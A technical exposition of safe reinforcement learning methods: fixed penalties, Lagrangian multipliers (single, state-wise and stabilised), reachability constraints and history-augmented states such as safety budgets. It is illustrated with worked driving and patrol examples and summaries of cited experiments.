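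A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, modified so that a collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. It compared TRPO, a standard algorithm, with two methods that limit cost (one of which automatically tunes the penalty as a multiplier) and with TRPO using the learned penalty. Over 10 runs each, the first three earned higher returns but kept colliding, even with the cost limit set to zero. The learned penalty sharply reduced the failure rate but also lowered returns. For plain TRPO, this mainly shows that a penalty of 1 was too small. A well-chosen fixed penalty might have done as well, but the learned penalty has the advantage that nobody had to choose it. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the gap between the lowest and highest values as a rule with no new settings to tune.

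The method treats all unsafe states as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase should count for less than hitting a baby, and suggest weighting the penalty accordingly. A lighter penalty for the vase would no longer guarantee that the agent avoids breaking it, which is presumably what they intend.

### Penalties that are too large

Massiani and colleagues prove that a penalty far above the threshold is harmless in a deterministic system, but they expect it to harm performance where no policy can rule out failure. In the road example, suppose slowing in Hazard also carries a crash risk of 0.001, compared with 0.01 for going, and the car may stay parked in Clear for a reward of 0. Any penalty between about 94 and 23,000 then makes careful driving the best policy. Above that range, the best policy is to stay parked.

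A single penalty also cannot enforce a limited amount of risk. If a regulator allowed the car to go in half of all hazards at p = 0.01, it would go in all of them with a penalty below 82.7 and in none with a higher penalty. At exactly 82.7, the two actions tie and every mixture of them is optimal. For this reason, Massiani and colleagues consider penalties alone ill-suited to tasks that permit some risk.

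The more common complaint is that large penalties slow learning or make the agent explore too little. When Thomas and colleagues fixed the penalty C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but the robots took longer to earn high rewards. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) tested penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for breaking a constraint, in a system where a separate filter corrects unsafe actions. Under standard training, a penalty of 0.1 gave the highest return.

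The smallest sufficient penalty also makes learning slow, because it leaves the two actions almost tied in value. At p = 0.01 and a penalty of 85, the car would have to go in Hazard about 200,000 times before the difference in value was as large as the random error in its estimate. With a penalty of 100 it would need about 4,600 attempts, and with 1,000 only about 120. A larger penalty therefore helps the agent learn faster not to go in Hazard, but it does harm when the agent also avoids going in states where it should go.

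At p = 0.01, an agent that cannot tell Clear from Hazard goes everywhere if the penalty is below about 1,090 and slows everywhere if it is higher. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) observed something similar in Island Navigation, a grid world in which stepping into water ends the episode with a penalty. They used four different islands so that the agent could not memorise one route. After some early failures, a standard deep Q-network gave low values to both safe and risky squares, and the agent moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. The same kind of network learned to reach the goal when its input also included each square's distance from the water.

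Mani and colleagues attribute this timidity to primacy bias, the lasting influence of early experience. An agent that fails early stops exploring and never collects the experience needed to correct its estimates. They found the same pattern in a simulated robot hand turning a pen without dropping it. As they tightened the limit on expected drops, the hand dropped the pen less often but also did less, and at a limit of 0.01 it stopped moving. This experiment varied a limit rather than a penalty, but they consider the two essentially equivalent. In the grid world, resetting the network, a known remedy for primacy bias, caused many more failures without improving performance much.

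Their alternative leaves the penalty alone and improves the agent's description of the state. A second network learns from past episodes to predict how many steps away the next unsafe state is, and the agent receives that prediction as an input. (A penalty scaled by estimated risk would change the reward instead.) With one constrained learning method, this raised the hand's average return from 4,154 to 7,176 and reduced the number of drops during training from 6,667 to 4,797. In a driving simulator, the success rate rose from 9 to 47 percent, and the total cost of collisions fell from 2,715 to 1,997. These are averages over five runs, and some vary widely between runs, but the improvement in both return and safety suggests that much of the timidity came from difficulty telling states apart. However, the second network rates a state as safe when failure is unavoidable but many steps away.

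Another way to keep an agent from becoming overly cautious early in training is to teach it the task first. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with agents penalized 1 or 1,000 for each violation. For a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone), those agents started with a policy that could already follow a flight path, so that the penalty would not disrupt their initial exploration.

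The proof that larger penalties do no harm may not carry over to neural networks. It relies on the penalty lowering the values of doomed states without affecting safe ones, but when a network lowers its estimate for one state, it usually changes its estimates for similar states too. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case. A later paper, *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025), combines penalties with a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. It shows that the combination can approximate the strictly constrained problem as closely as desired. In the paper's experiments, the combination also made policies more resistant to disturbances.

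## Safety limits and their prices: one multiplier or one for each state

Any fixed penalty implies some accepted rate of crashes, which the designer discovers only after training. The opposite approach is to fix the rate and let training find the penalty. A constrained Markov decision process does this by adding a cost, kept apart from the reward, and a limit d on that cost. The agent's task is to

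maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, usually discounted like the return. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

### The case for a limit

Suppose the rule for the two-state road allows at most one crash per thousand journeys. This limit stays the same whatever the crash probability p is, but the smallest penalty that makes the car slow down in Hazard is 2.7 at p = 0.05 and 983 at p = 0.001. Doubling every reward also doubles the penalty needed, without changing the limit.

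Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that no known formula turns a safety requirement into the right trade-off between reward and penalty, so a designer cannot check a trade-off before training. They also argue that a cost kept separate from the reward carries over between tasks. A rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another.

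They also argue that a fixed trade-off ignores safety during training. This is true, but the most common way of enforcing a limit has the same weakness, because it usually starts with a penalty near zero and raises it only after the agent has done some harm.

Critics object that someone still has to define the cost, and that a badly defined cost is as dangerous as a badly defined reward. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn costs from human judgements, as they already do with rewards. Designers must still choose the limit, d. A regulator can debate whether one crash per thousand journeys is acceptable, but a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode in a simulated maze has no comparable real-world meaning. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often set the limit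 arbitrarily.

A limit also gives the agent no reward for staying well below it. If taking more risk raises the return, the policy with the highest return will take as much risk as the limit allows.

### How training finds the price

The usual method turns the limit into a price. It subtracts the excess cost, times a multiplier λ that may not be negative, from the return:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

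This expression is the Lagrangian. Suppose λ is chosen after the policy, to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, raising λ without end drives L towards minus infinity. If the policy keeps to the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. Choosing the policy that maximizes this smallest L is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem. Training reverses the order by setting λ first and then fitting the policy to it. As Spoor and colleagues recount, Paternain and others proved in 2019 that the reversal does not change the best achievable value.

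Once λ is fixed, λd is a constant, and the agent faces an ordinary problem with the reward

r − λc

A fixed multiplier is therefore equivalent to a penalty. On the road, with a cost of 1 per crash, λ = 10 subtracts 10 points for each crash. At p = 0.05, going in Hazard is then worth 17.89, less than the 18.26 for slowing, so the car slows. At p = 0.01, going is worth 18.98, so the car goes.

What the Lagrangian method adds is a rule for changing the price:

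new λ = max(λ + η × (J_C − d), 0)

where η is a learning rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned price of violation, which rises while cost is over budget and can fall once the policy is safely below it.

The documentation page SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, from a library of safe learning algorithms, has example settings for one cycle. The limit is 25, λ starts at 0.001 and η is 0.035. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy, and their average cost is 50. By the rule above, λ rises by 0.035 × 25, to 0.876. The algorithm then updates the policy, using the advantage of each action, which is the amount by which its value exceeds the policy's average in that state. It computes one advantage for reward, A_R, and one for cost, A_C, and combines them:

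(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing as λ grows. An action with an advantage of 1 in reward and 2 in cost scored 0.997 with the old λ and scores −0.40 with the new one, so the update makes that action less likely. If the next batch has an average cost of 20, λ falls to 0.701, and the cycle repeats.

The designer no longer chooses the multiplier but must still choose its starting value and learning rate. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to a similar library, large values can leave the agent with little reward, and small ones can let it break the limit. The method is appealing because it needs few changes to an ordinary algorithm. In tests by Ray and colleagues, it also did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate method that recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update.

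### Why the price swings

The road example shows what can go wrong. Suppose p is 0.01, and treat the discount as a 10 percent chance that the journey ends after each step. A car that always goes then crashes on 8.2 journeys in a thousand, while the limit is 1 in a thousand. Suppose also that η = 1,000, λ starts at zero, and the agent finds the best policy for the current λ in every round.

While the car goes in Hazard, λ rises by 7.2 per round. After 12 rounds it reaches about 86, past the threshold of 82.7, and the car begins to slow in Hazard. Crashes stop, λ falls by 1 per round, and four rounds later the car is going again. From then on it goes in about one round in eight. The crash rate averaged over many rounds equals the limit, but the rate in any one round is either zero or about eight times the limit. The best policy within the limit would randomly choose to go in about one hazard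 in eight, but no fixed value of λ makes it the only optimal policy.

Neural networks change more gradually than this, which adds a delay. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the swings in terms of control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, so it keeps rising while cost is above the limit, even if cost is already falling. It peaks when cost reaches the limit, and the policy then becomes too cautious. They add two terms to the sum, one proportional to the current excess and one to the latest increase in cost. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the swings to the same lag. They use a controller designed to reject disturbances and report up to 74 percent fewer violations.

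Spoor and colleagues tested how much the choice of update rule matters. They first trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight simulated tasks, to map the return available at each level of cost. They then compared the best fixed multiplier with the plain update and with Stooke's, in 2,480 runs altogether. No method was consistently best. On a task of reaching goals among hazards, with a cost limit of 10, the plain update had a return of 6.6 at a cost of 9.1, while Stooke's had a return of 22.3 at a cost of 27.5. On a circling task with a limit of 25, both stayed within the limit and Stooke's had the higher return. The comparison is not a full test of Stooke's method because Spoor and colleagues set its term for the latest increase in cost to zero.

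In the same runs, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the plain update's return on the goal task from 22.8 to 6.6 but made no clear difference on the circling task.

### A limit for every state

Even a perfectly steady multiplier enforces a safety limit only on average. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) object that an average over starting states allows any particular state to be unsafe. In their emergency braking example, a policy that brakes too late from some starting states can still meet the limit by doing well from others.

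They propose a separate limit for each starting state from which safety is possible:

v_C(s) ≤ d

where v_C(s) is the expected total cost from s onwards. This is weaker than the state-wise constraint on every transition, because it still averages over what may happen after s. But a good result from one starting state can no longer make up for a bad result from another.

A limit for every state requires a multiplier for every state, λ(s). There are infinitely many states on a continuous road, so a neural network takes the state as input and outputs the multiplier. In each state, the policy then favours actions with a high value of

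Q(s, a) − λ(s) × Q_C(s, a)

where Q is the action value and Q_C is the expected total cost after taking the action. This is a state-conditioned penalty that training sets, unlike the Hazard-only charge, which the designer wrote by hand.

At the solution, the multiplier λ(s) is zero in states where the policy would stay below the limit without a penalty, and it can be positive where the limit constrains the policy. In a state from which no policy can meet the limit, v_C(s) − d is always positive, so every update raises λ(s), and it grows without bound. The policy there then minimizes cost regardless of reward.

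A network cannot output infinity, so Ma and colleagues treat any multiplier above 2 as infinite in their navigation tasks. In one episode, the multiplier rose above 2 as moving blocks came close to the robot. The robot turned and waited, the blocks moved away, and the multiplier fell. Since the robot could evidently still reach safety, a high multiplier is better read as a warning than as proof that harm is unavoidable.

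The main test used two tasks in which at most 10 percent of steps were allowed to be unsafe. Ma and colleagues counted how many of 100 test episodes exceeded that rate. In the first task, 3 did with the multiplier network, compared with 52 and 66 for two algorithms with a single multiplier. In the second, the counts were 8, 69 and 47, in the same order. The single-multiplier counts are roughly what one would expect from a limit on the average, since a policy whose average is right at the limit exceeds it in about half of its episodes.

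The network also reduced the overall rate of unsafe steps to about 6 percent, compared with 10 to 12 percent for the single multipliers. A single multiplier with a limit of 6 percent might also have avoided many of the dangerous episodes, but Ma and colleagues did not try one. Their method also used a different underlying learning algorithm from the others. The experiment therefore shows that the full method was safer, but not how much of the improvement came from λ(s).

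The network gave lower returns: 17.1 compared with 18.8 and 20.5 in the first task, and 7.5 compared with 12.5 and 11.0 in the second. Ma and colleagues nevertheless state a theorem that, under convexity assumptions, the state-wise problem yields at least as much return as the average one. They also prove that when all starting states can be made safe, every policy that meets the state-wise limit meets the average limit, so the state-wise problem cannot yield more return in that case.

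### The worst moment instead of the total

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep λ(s) but replace the expected total cost with the worst moment of the journey. A function h(s) measures how far a state is from breaking the rule, and is positive when the state breaks it. The safety value of a state is the highest h on the path that follows, and it satisfies

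V_h(s) = max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

Suppose a car must keep at least 5 metres from the vehicle in front, so h is 5 minus the gap. Gaps of 20, 8, 3 and 12 metres give h values of −15, −3, 2 and −7. The average is well below zero, but the maximum is 2, so the journey fails. A limit of zero violations would also reject this journey. Unlike a count of violations, the maximum also shows how close a compliant journey came to a violation.

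If V_h(s) is at most zero, the policy can continue from s without ever breaking the rule. Yu and colleagues call the set of such states the feasible set. Any state outside the largest possible feasible set is either already unsafe or will inevitably become unsafe. λ(s) would diverge in those states, so they cap it at a large value. In a simple test system, a point accelerates along a line and must not go too far or too fast. The learned feasible set for this system closely matched the one computed numerically.

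In a harder test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that extended above and below its permitted altitude. The new method learned to track the circle inside the permitted band and to leave it where the circle went outside. Methods with a single multiplier or a fixed penalty got higher returns by breaking the altitude limit. A method with a hand-designed safety function stayed within the band by flying only horizontally. All of these methods used the same underlying algorithm, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in *Feasible Actor-Critic*. But the new method changed both the multiplier and the measure of safety, so again it is hard to attribute the results to λ(s) alone.

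The guarantees apply to the end of training. Yu and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions and the multiplier learns more slowly than the policy. They also report more violations early in training, because the agent explores the edge of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it.

### Steadying a network of multipliers

A multiplier network has the same swings as a single multiplier, plus some of its own. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes of these additional swings. When the network raises the multiplier at a hazard, it also raises the multiplier in similar states, including safe ones. And when the policy learns to avoid a hazard, new experience no longer contains it, so the network can stop assigning a high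 multiplier there. Lipton and colleagues found the same kind of forgetting in action values.

The plain update also adjusts the network's weights rather than the multipliers directly, so a step meant to raise λ(s) by a given amount in one state may raise it by a different amount and change the multipliers in other states.

The first remedy is a quadratic penalty. If F(s) is the expected future cost, which should be zero, the policy now minimizes the negative of its return plus, in each state where the cost is positive,

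λ(s) × F(s) + (ρ/2) × F(s)²

The price of a small further increase in cost is then λ(s) + ρF(s). With λ(s) = 1, ρ = 5 and F(s) = 0.4, the price is 3 before the multiplier network has changed, and it returns to 1 when the violation ends. The extra term works much like Stooke's proportional term, but separately in each state. Training raises ρ by 1 percent whenever the overall violation exceeds 1/ρ, up to a maximum of 5. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) also uses a quadratic penalty, for policies that generate actions by refining random noise, and reports that these policies met the limit on every task tested.

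The second remedy changes how the multiplier network learns. For each sampled state, the algorithm calculates the value the multiplier should have,

target(s) = max{λ(s) + ρF(s), 0}

and fits the network to these targets by minimizing the squared error. The sample includes states whose multipliers should stay as they are, so the fit resists unwanted changes there. One step of this fitting moves the weights in the same direction as the plain update wherever the target is positive. The benefit has to come from taking several steps towards a fixed target, since the later steps can correct the side effects of the first. In the experiments, the algorithm took five such steps after every 200 updates of the policy.

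Zhang, Yang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy the training converges to is optimal. The proof assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly, that each policy update finds the true optimum, and that return is concave and cost convex in the policy. They acknowledge that they need the last assumption to guarantee a solution of the required kind. That assumption does not generally hold for neural-network policies, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

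Those experiments covered eight simulated tasks, with five runs of 4 million steps for each. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared eight methods, relaxing the limit on F from 0 to 0.1 to keep the policies from becoming too conservative. The new method had the best combination of return and cost, averaged over the last tenth of training. The paper plots the scores but doesn't tabulate them, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. A single multiplier and an ordinary multiplier network both oscillated strongly. Replacing the fitting with the plain update, while keeping the quadratic penalty, made training less stable, which is good evidence that the fitting matters.

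Maps of the learned multipliers show that the values around an obstacle rose with the robot's speed, because a faster robot needs more room to brake. The values inside the obstacle fell, because a faster robot leaves sooner. The ordinary network rated almost every location as dangerous at high speed.

### Is one price too blunt?

A single multiplier can also be used with a state-wise limit. Zhao and colleagues describe methods that subtract λ × (cost − w) from the reward at every step, where w is the limit for that step. Zhang, Yang and colleagues object that this penalty is uniform, so the policy becomes too cautious in safe regions and remains unsafe in dangerous ones.

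In the road example, a single multiplier can make the car slow in some states and not others, because the expected penalty is the multiplier times the risk of a crash. Going in Clear carries no crash risk at that step, so no multiplier, however high, makes the car slow there. The car can also behave differently in different hazards. If going gains 1 point in every hazard, a multiplier of 50 stops the car where the risk is 5 percent, because the expected penalty is 2.5 points, and lets it go where the risk is 1 percent, because the expected penalty is only 0.5 points.

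The objection holds when going gains more in the more dangerous state. Suppose going gains 10 points in the 5 percent hazard and still gains 1 point in the 1 percent hazard, and a rule allows going only where the risk is below 2 percent. The car stops in the 5 percent hazard only if the multiplier is above about 183, but any multiplier above about 83 also stops it in the 1 percent hazard, where the rule allows it to go. The right policy therefore needs a separate multiplier for each hazard, such as 200 in the 5 percent hazard and 0 in the 1 percent hazard.

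For a more direct comparison, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, ran both kinds of multiplier on the same underlying algorithm in two driving simulators. One rewards progress along a road with a speed limit. The other, MetaDrive, has traffic and obstacles. Cost counts the steps spent speeding in the first, and in collisions or off the road in the second:

| Method | Speed limit: reward | Speed limit: cost | MetaDrive: success | MetaDrive: cost |
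|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learned multiplier | 566 | 7.3 | 74% | 9.2 |
| Multiplier network | 632 | 7.8 | 68% | 3.3 |
| One fixed penalty on excess cost | 685 | 5.4 | 73% | 4.3 |

In MetaDrive, agents trained with the single multiplier incurred nearly three times the cost of those trained with the network, but they did not seem overly cautious, since they reached the destination more often. On the speed-limit road, they earned less reward at a similar cost, which might reflect excess caution, although the confidence intervals overlap. The criticism that a single multiplier is both too lax and too cautious thus has some support, but each half is supported by a different task. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, the agents trained with single multipliers were also more dangerous, and they earned more reward. None of these experiments measured caution separately in safe and dangerous regions, so none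 tests the criticism directly.

A multiplier for each state does not make a policy safe in absolute terms either. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) used this method to train a policy for simulated motorway driving. By the end of training, the policy failed less than half as often as one trained with the same algorithm but no constraint. Across 1,000 test episodes, it still crashed or left the road in 31 percent of episodes with light traffic and 54 percent of those with dense traffic.

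The practical argument for a single number is that it is simpler and steadier. *SafeRL-Kit* found that both kinds of multiplier were sensitive to their learning rate, the network especially. Its alternative, in the last row of the table, has no multiplier to learn. The policy minimizes

−Q(s, a) + κ × max{0, Q_C(s, a) − d}

with κ fixed at 5. A theorem from optimization says that this has the same solutions as the constrained problem if κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier the problem needs. When κ was too small, the cost sometimes failed to settle, but above a certain size the learning curves were almost identical. The method was the best of the three on the speed-limit road, and in MetaDrive it came close to the network's cost with a higher success rate. Zhang and colleagues were testing their own proposal here, and the theorem offers nothing for states where safety is impossible,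 because the multiplier needed there is infinite.

Still, the result weakens the case for learning a separate multiplier for every state. The fixed penalty has a single coefficient but applies only where the predicted cost exceeds the limit, so the agent's penalty still depends on the state.

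## When the present state is not enough: adding history

The penalties and multipliers described so far depend only on the agent's present state and action, but some safety rules also depend on the past. For example, a driver who has been at the wheel for nine hours should pull over where a rested driver may carry on. If the state describes only the road and the traffic, the two drivers get the same reward for the same action.

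### Rules that no such reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that some tasks cannot be expressed with a reward that depends only on the present state and action. One of its examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one of the states. Suppose a driver alternates between day and night shifts and must drive in one and rest in the other. Two policies obey this rule, driving only by day and driving only at night. The other two policies break it, since driving in both shifts is dangerous and resting in both is useless.

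The driver's choice doesn't affect which shift comes next, so the value of a policy is the sum of the values of its two choices. Let D be the extra value of driving instead of resting by day, and N the same by night. Compared with resting in both shifts, the two good policies, driving only by day and driving only by night, are worth D and N more, and driving in both is worth D + N more. Both good policies are better than resting in both shifts only if D and N are positive, but then driving in both shifts is better than either. A designer can make one of the good policies the best, for example by rewarding driving by day and resting by night, but cannot leave the driver free to choose between the two.

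The rule "always move in the same direction" on a grid similarly has no suitable reward. The paper also reports experiments on randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. An efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. However, a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

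Random sets of policies are not much like safety rules, and most designers would be content with one good policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any single deterministic policy that depends only on the present state, some reward makes it optimal. A reward can therefore always express "go in Clear, slow in Hazard". Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard: the reward must rank all policies in the right order, because training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy and the ranking of the others therefore matters too.

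By that standard, a cost limit is expressible only if every policy meets it or none does. When a task combines several rewards, a single reward can represent only a fixed weighting of them. Under a limit of one crash per thousand journeys, no extra return makes up for exceeding the limit, and a policy well inside it gains nothing by crashing less. A fixed penalty per crash would let enough extra return offset crashes over the limit, and would still reward a policy well inside the limit for crashing less.

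A reward based only on the present state also cannot express caution about gambles. An agent that maximizes its average return prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a certain 5, because the gamble averages 5.5. To make the agent more cautious, a designer might want to score the total return on a curve that flattens as the total rises. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no second reward reproduces such a curve on every conceivable path through the environment. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on what the agent has already earned, which the present state may not record. They mention an exception for environments that branch like a tree, where only one route leads to each state and the state therefore identifies the whole history.

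Their third class of tasks concerns what the agent *could* do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a known environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalize them, but no single reward does this in every environment. The rule "never enter a doomed state" has the same problem, since better brakes change which states are doomed. Adding history does not help, because the missing information is about how the environment works. For collisions, a large enough crash penalty teaches the agent to avoid doomed states without a list, so the limitation matters less there than in tasks where losing the way back is itself the harm.

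### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which even one good policy is out of reach. A guard robot patrols a hall and two rooms. From the hall it must go to one of the rooms, and from a room it can either stay or return to the hall. It must spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the remaining time as possible in the hall. If the robot chooses between its two available moves by flipping a fair coin at every step, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place, which is the best possible result.

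Now suppose the robot earns 1 for each step in the hall, λ₁ for each step in the first room and λ₂ for each step in the second:

- If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the hall every second step. That leaves half the time for two rooms that need two thirds of it.
- If either weight is above 1, the best policy is to stay for good in the room that pays more.
- If one weight is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the robot never visits the room with the lower weight.
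- If both are exactly 1, every step earns the same and all policies tie.

No fixed weighting makes the right patrol the only optimal policy. The two-state road had the same problem, where no penalty made going in one of every eight hazards the only optimal policy.

A robot with memory does not need the coin. It can spend two steps in the first room, one in the hall, two in the second room and one in the hall, then repeat.

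### When reward is enough

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which preferences a reward can represent. They start from a designer's preferences between histories and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions are the classical axioms of expected utility. The designer must be able to compare any two options (indifference is allowed), and the preferences must not be circular. Mixing both options with the same third one must not change which is preferred (independence). If three options are ranked from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one (continuity).

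These four conditions guarantee that a reward exists, but it may depend on the entire history. A fifth condition removes that dependence. It says that adding the same step before two different histories may scale the difference between them by a factor specific to that step, but may not reverse the preference. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if they can be represented by a reward that depends only on the latest step, with a discount that may vary from step to step. They also formalized the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

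The driver's rule violates the fifth condition, because driving by day reverses the preference between driving and resting at night. Adding the previous choice to the state fixes this. A reward of 1 for doing the opposite of the previous choice, with equal rewards for both choices on the first shift, makes both good policies optimal and both bad ones suboptimal.

A limit on average cost violates independence and continuity instead, and adding memory does not fix this. Suppose a courier may average at most 0.1 scrapes a day. A careful day earns 1 with no scrapes, while a fast day earns 2 with 0.2 scrapes. The fast day exceeds the limit, so the careful day ranks higher. If the courier tosses a coin each morning and stays at home on tails, the fast plan averages 0.1 scrapes a day, which is within the limit, and earns an average of 1, compared with 0.5 for the careful plan. The fast plan now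 ranks higher, although the same coin toss applies to both plans.

Even a complete record of one day cannot show whether the courier is staying within the average limit. A designer can avoid this problem by keeping one running total over a task that never ends, or by applying the limit to each journey separately.

### The multiplier as a running account

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues record the history in the multipliers, whose current values the policy receives as inputs along with the ordinary state. During training, the algorithm samples many combinations of multipliers, and the policy learns the best response to each. The usual multiplier update runs only after training, while the robot is working.

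Their run of the monitoring problem updated the multipliers every 10 steps, with a rate of 0.5. Ten steps without a visit to a room raise its multiplier by 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17, and ten steps spent entirely in the room lower it by about 0.33. The multiplier measures how far the robot has fallen short of the required time in that room. Once a room's multiplier passes 1 and is the higher of the two, the robot goes to that room and stays until the multiplier falls again. The robot did not spend the required third of its time in the room during any single period, but it averaged exactly a third over 1,000 periods.

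The theorem behind the method guarantees that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. The main reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks as the update rate does. The proof assumes that some policy meets the requirements by some margin, and that each period gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's averages. In a larger test, the robot had to spend 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

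Switching between policies learned in advance is also fast. By contrast, a standard method that retrained its policy as the multiplier changed took about 8,000 periods to adjust its behaviour after the multiplier passed 1.

Long-run averages suit a patrol but not a rule about crashes. If the cost is 1 for a crash, the multiplier stays at zero until the first crash. On the two-state road with p = 0.01, a car that could carry on after a crash would go every time it met a hazard until it crashed, and then drive carefully until the multiplier had fallen far enough for it to take the risk again.

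### The safety budget state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the limit to each journey. They add a safety budget state z, which starts at the allowed cost d. After a step with cost l it becomes

z′ = (z − l)/γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. Without discounting, this is plain subtraction. If γ_c is 0.9, a cost of 1 from a budget of 5 leaves 4.44 instead of 4, because later costs count for less. The agent receives its ordinary reward while z is at least zero and minus infinity once z is negative.

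A picture in Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues' *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) shows why the agent needs z. Two paths to a goal pass through a hazardous area and cross on the way. Suppose the robot may spend at most 5 seconds in the hazard. The green path uses 4 seconds before the crossing and 1 after it, and the blue path uses 1 before and 4 after, so both stay within the limit. A robot that reaches the crossing by green must continue on green, because it has 1 second left and switching to blue would bring its total to 8 seconds. A robot that arrives by blue can take either path. The correct choice at the crossing therefore depends on the robot's exposure so far, which can't be determined from its position alone.

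The same thing happens on the two-state road if a rule allows the car to go in Hazard once per journey. With p = 0.01 and the allowance unspent, going in Hazard is worth 19.08 and slowing is worth 18.61, so the car goes at the first hazard. It slows at every later hazard, although the road is identical.

Because z is an input, one trained policy can work with different limits, and the designer can use almost any learning algorithm. The method is also meant to make every journey comply, which is a stronger guarantee than compliance on average. But if no policy is certain to comply, every policy has an expected return of minus infinity, so their returns cannot be used to rank them. A large finite penalty avoids this but allows some violations. As with any limit, the agent also gains nothing by staying further below it than required, so near the end of a journey it will use leftover budget on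 any risk that increases its expected return.

In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, adding z helped even when the limit applied only on average. On a pendulum swing-up task, a standard multiplier method had trouble converging. With z added and the same settings, it kept the average cost within the limit almost throughout. Sootla and colleagues suggest that z helps because the agent can see at every step how close it is to a violation, whereas the ordinary method detects a violation only after the episode. These results come from three runs per method.

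They also tried starting training with a tight budget and then relaxing it. On harder navigation tasks, they raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Combined with z, this gave returns similar to Stooke's multiplier method, generally with less cost during training. It did not remove the burst of violations at the start, and it needed more experience because the agent in effect learned a series of policies.

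### Penalizing only the journeys that overspend

Minus infinity is a blunt penalty for a small excess. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) also add the cost so far to the state, but they use a finite penalty. There is no penalty while the total stays within the limit. On the step that exceeds it, the agent loses λ times the whole cost so far, and after that it loses λ times each further cost. With a limit of 4 and step costs of 1, 2, 2 and 1, the penalties are 0, 0, 5λ and λ, before the method scales them up to cancel the discount. The agent therefore loses λ times its total cost if it exceeds the limit and nothing if it doesn't, whereas an ordinary multiplier penalizes it in both cases.

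The illustration has three routes and a limit of 4 on expected cost. Two routes each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. Each route must be chosen with a probability of at least 0.1. With an ordinary multiplier λ, the third route is best when 3 − 3λ exceeds 8 − 5λ, which requires λ above 2.5. The new penalty does not reduce the third route's reward, so 3 only has to exceed 8 − 5λ, which requires λ above 1.

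The lower threshold is a smaller advantage than it seems, because both methods then arrive at the same policy. That policy takes the third route 80 percent of the time, for an expected reward of 4 and an expected cost of 3.4 (Jiang and colleagues report 3.8). The best policy under the limit takes the third route half the time and earns 5.5 at a cost of exactly 4, but neither method finds it. As in the monitoring problem, that policy is optimal only when all the others tie with it.

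Jiang and colleagues prove that the best policy under their reward keeps to the limit on expected cost if λ is at least

(best return with no limit − best return if every journey complies) / slack

The slack is the limit minus the largest expected cost that compliant journeys can contribute under any policy. Without the minimum probabilities, the example gives (8 − 3)/(4 − 3) = 5. If some policy can reach the limit exactly on every journey, the slack is zero and the formula gives no finite penalty.

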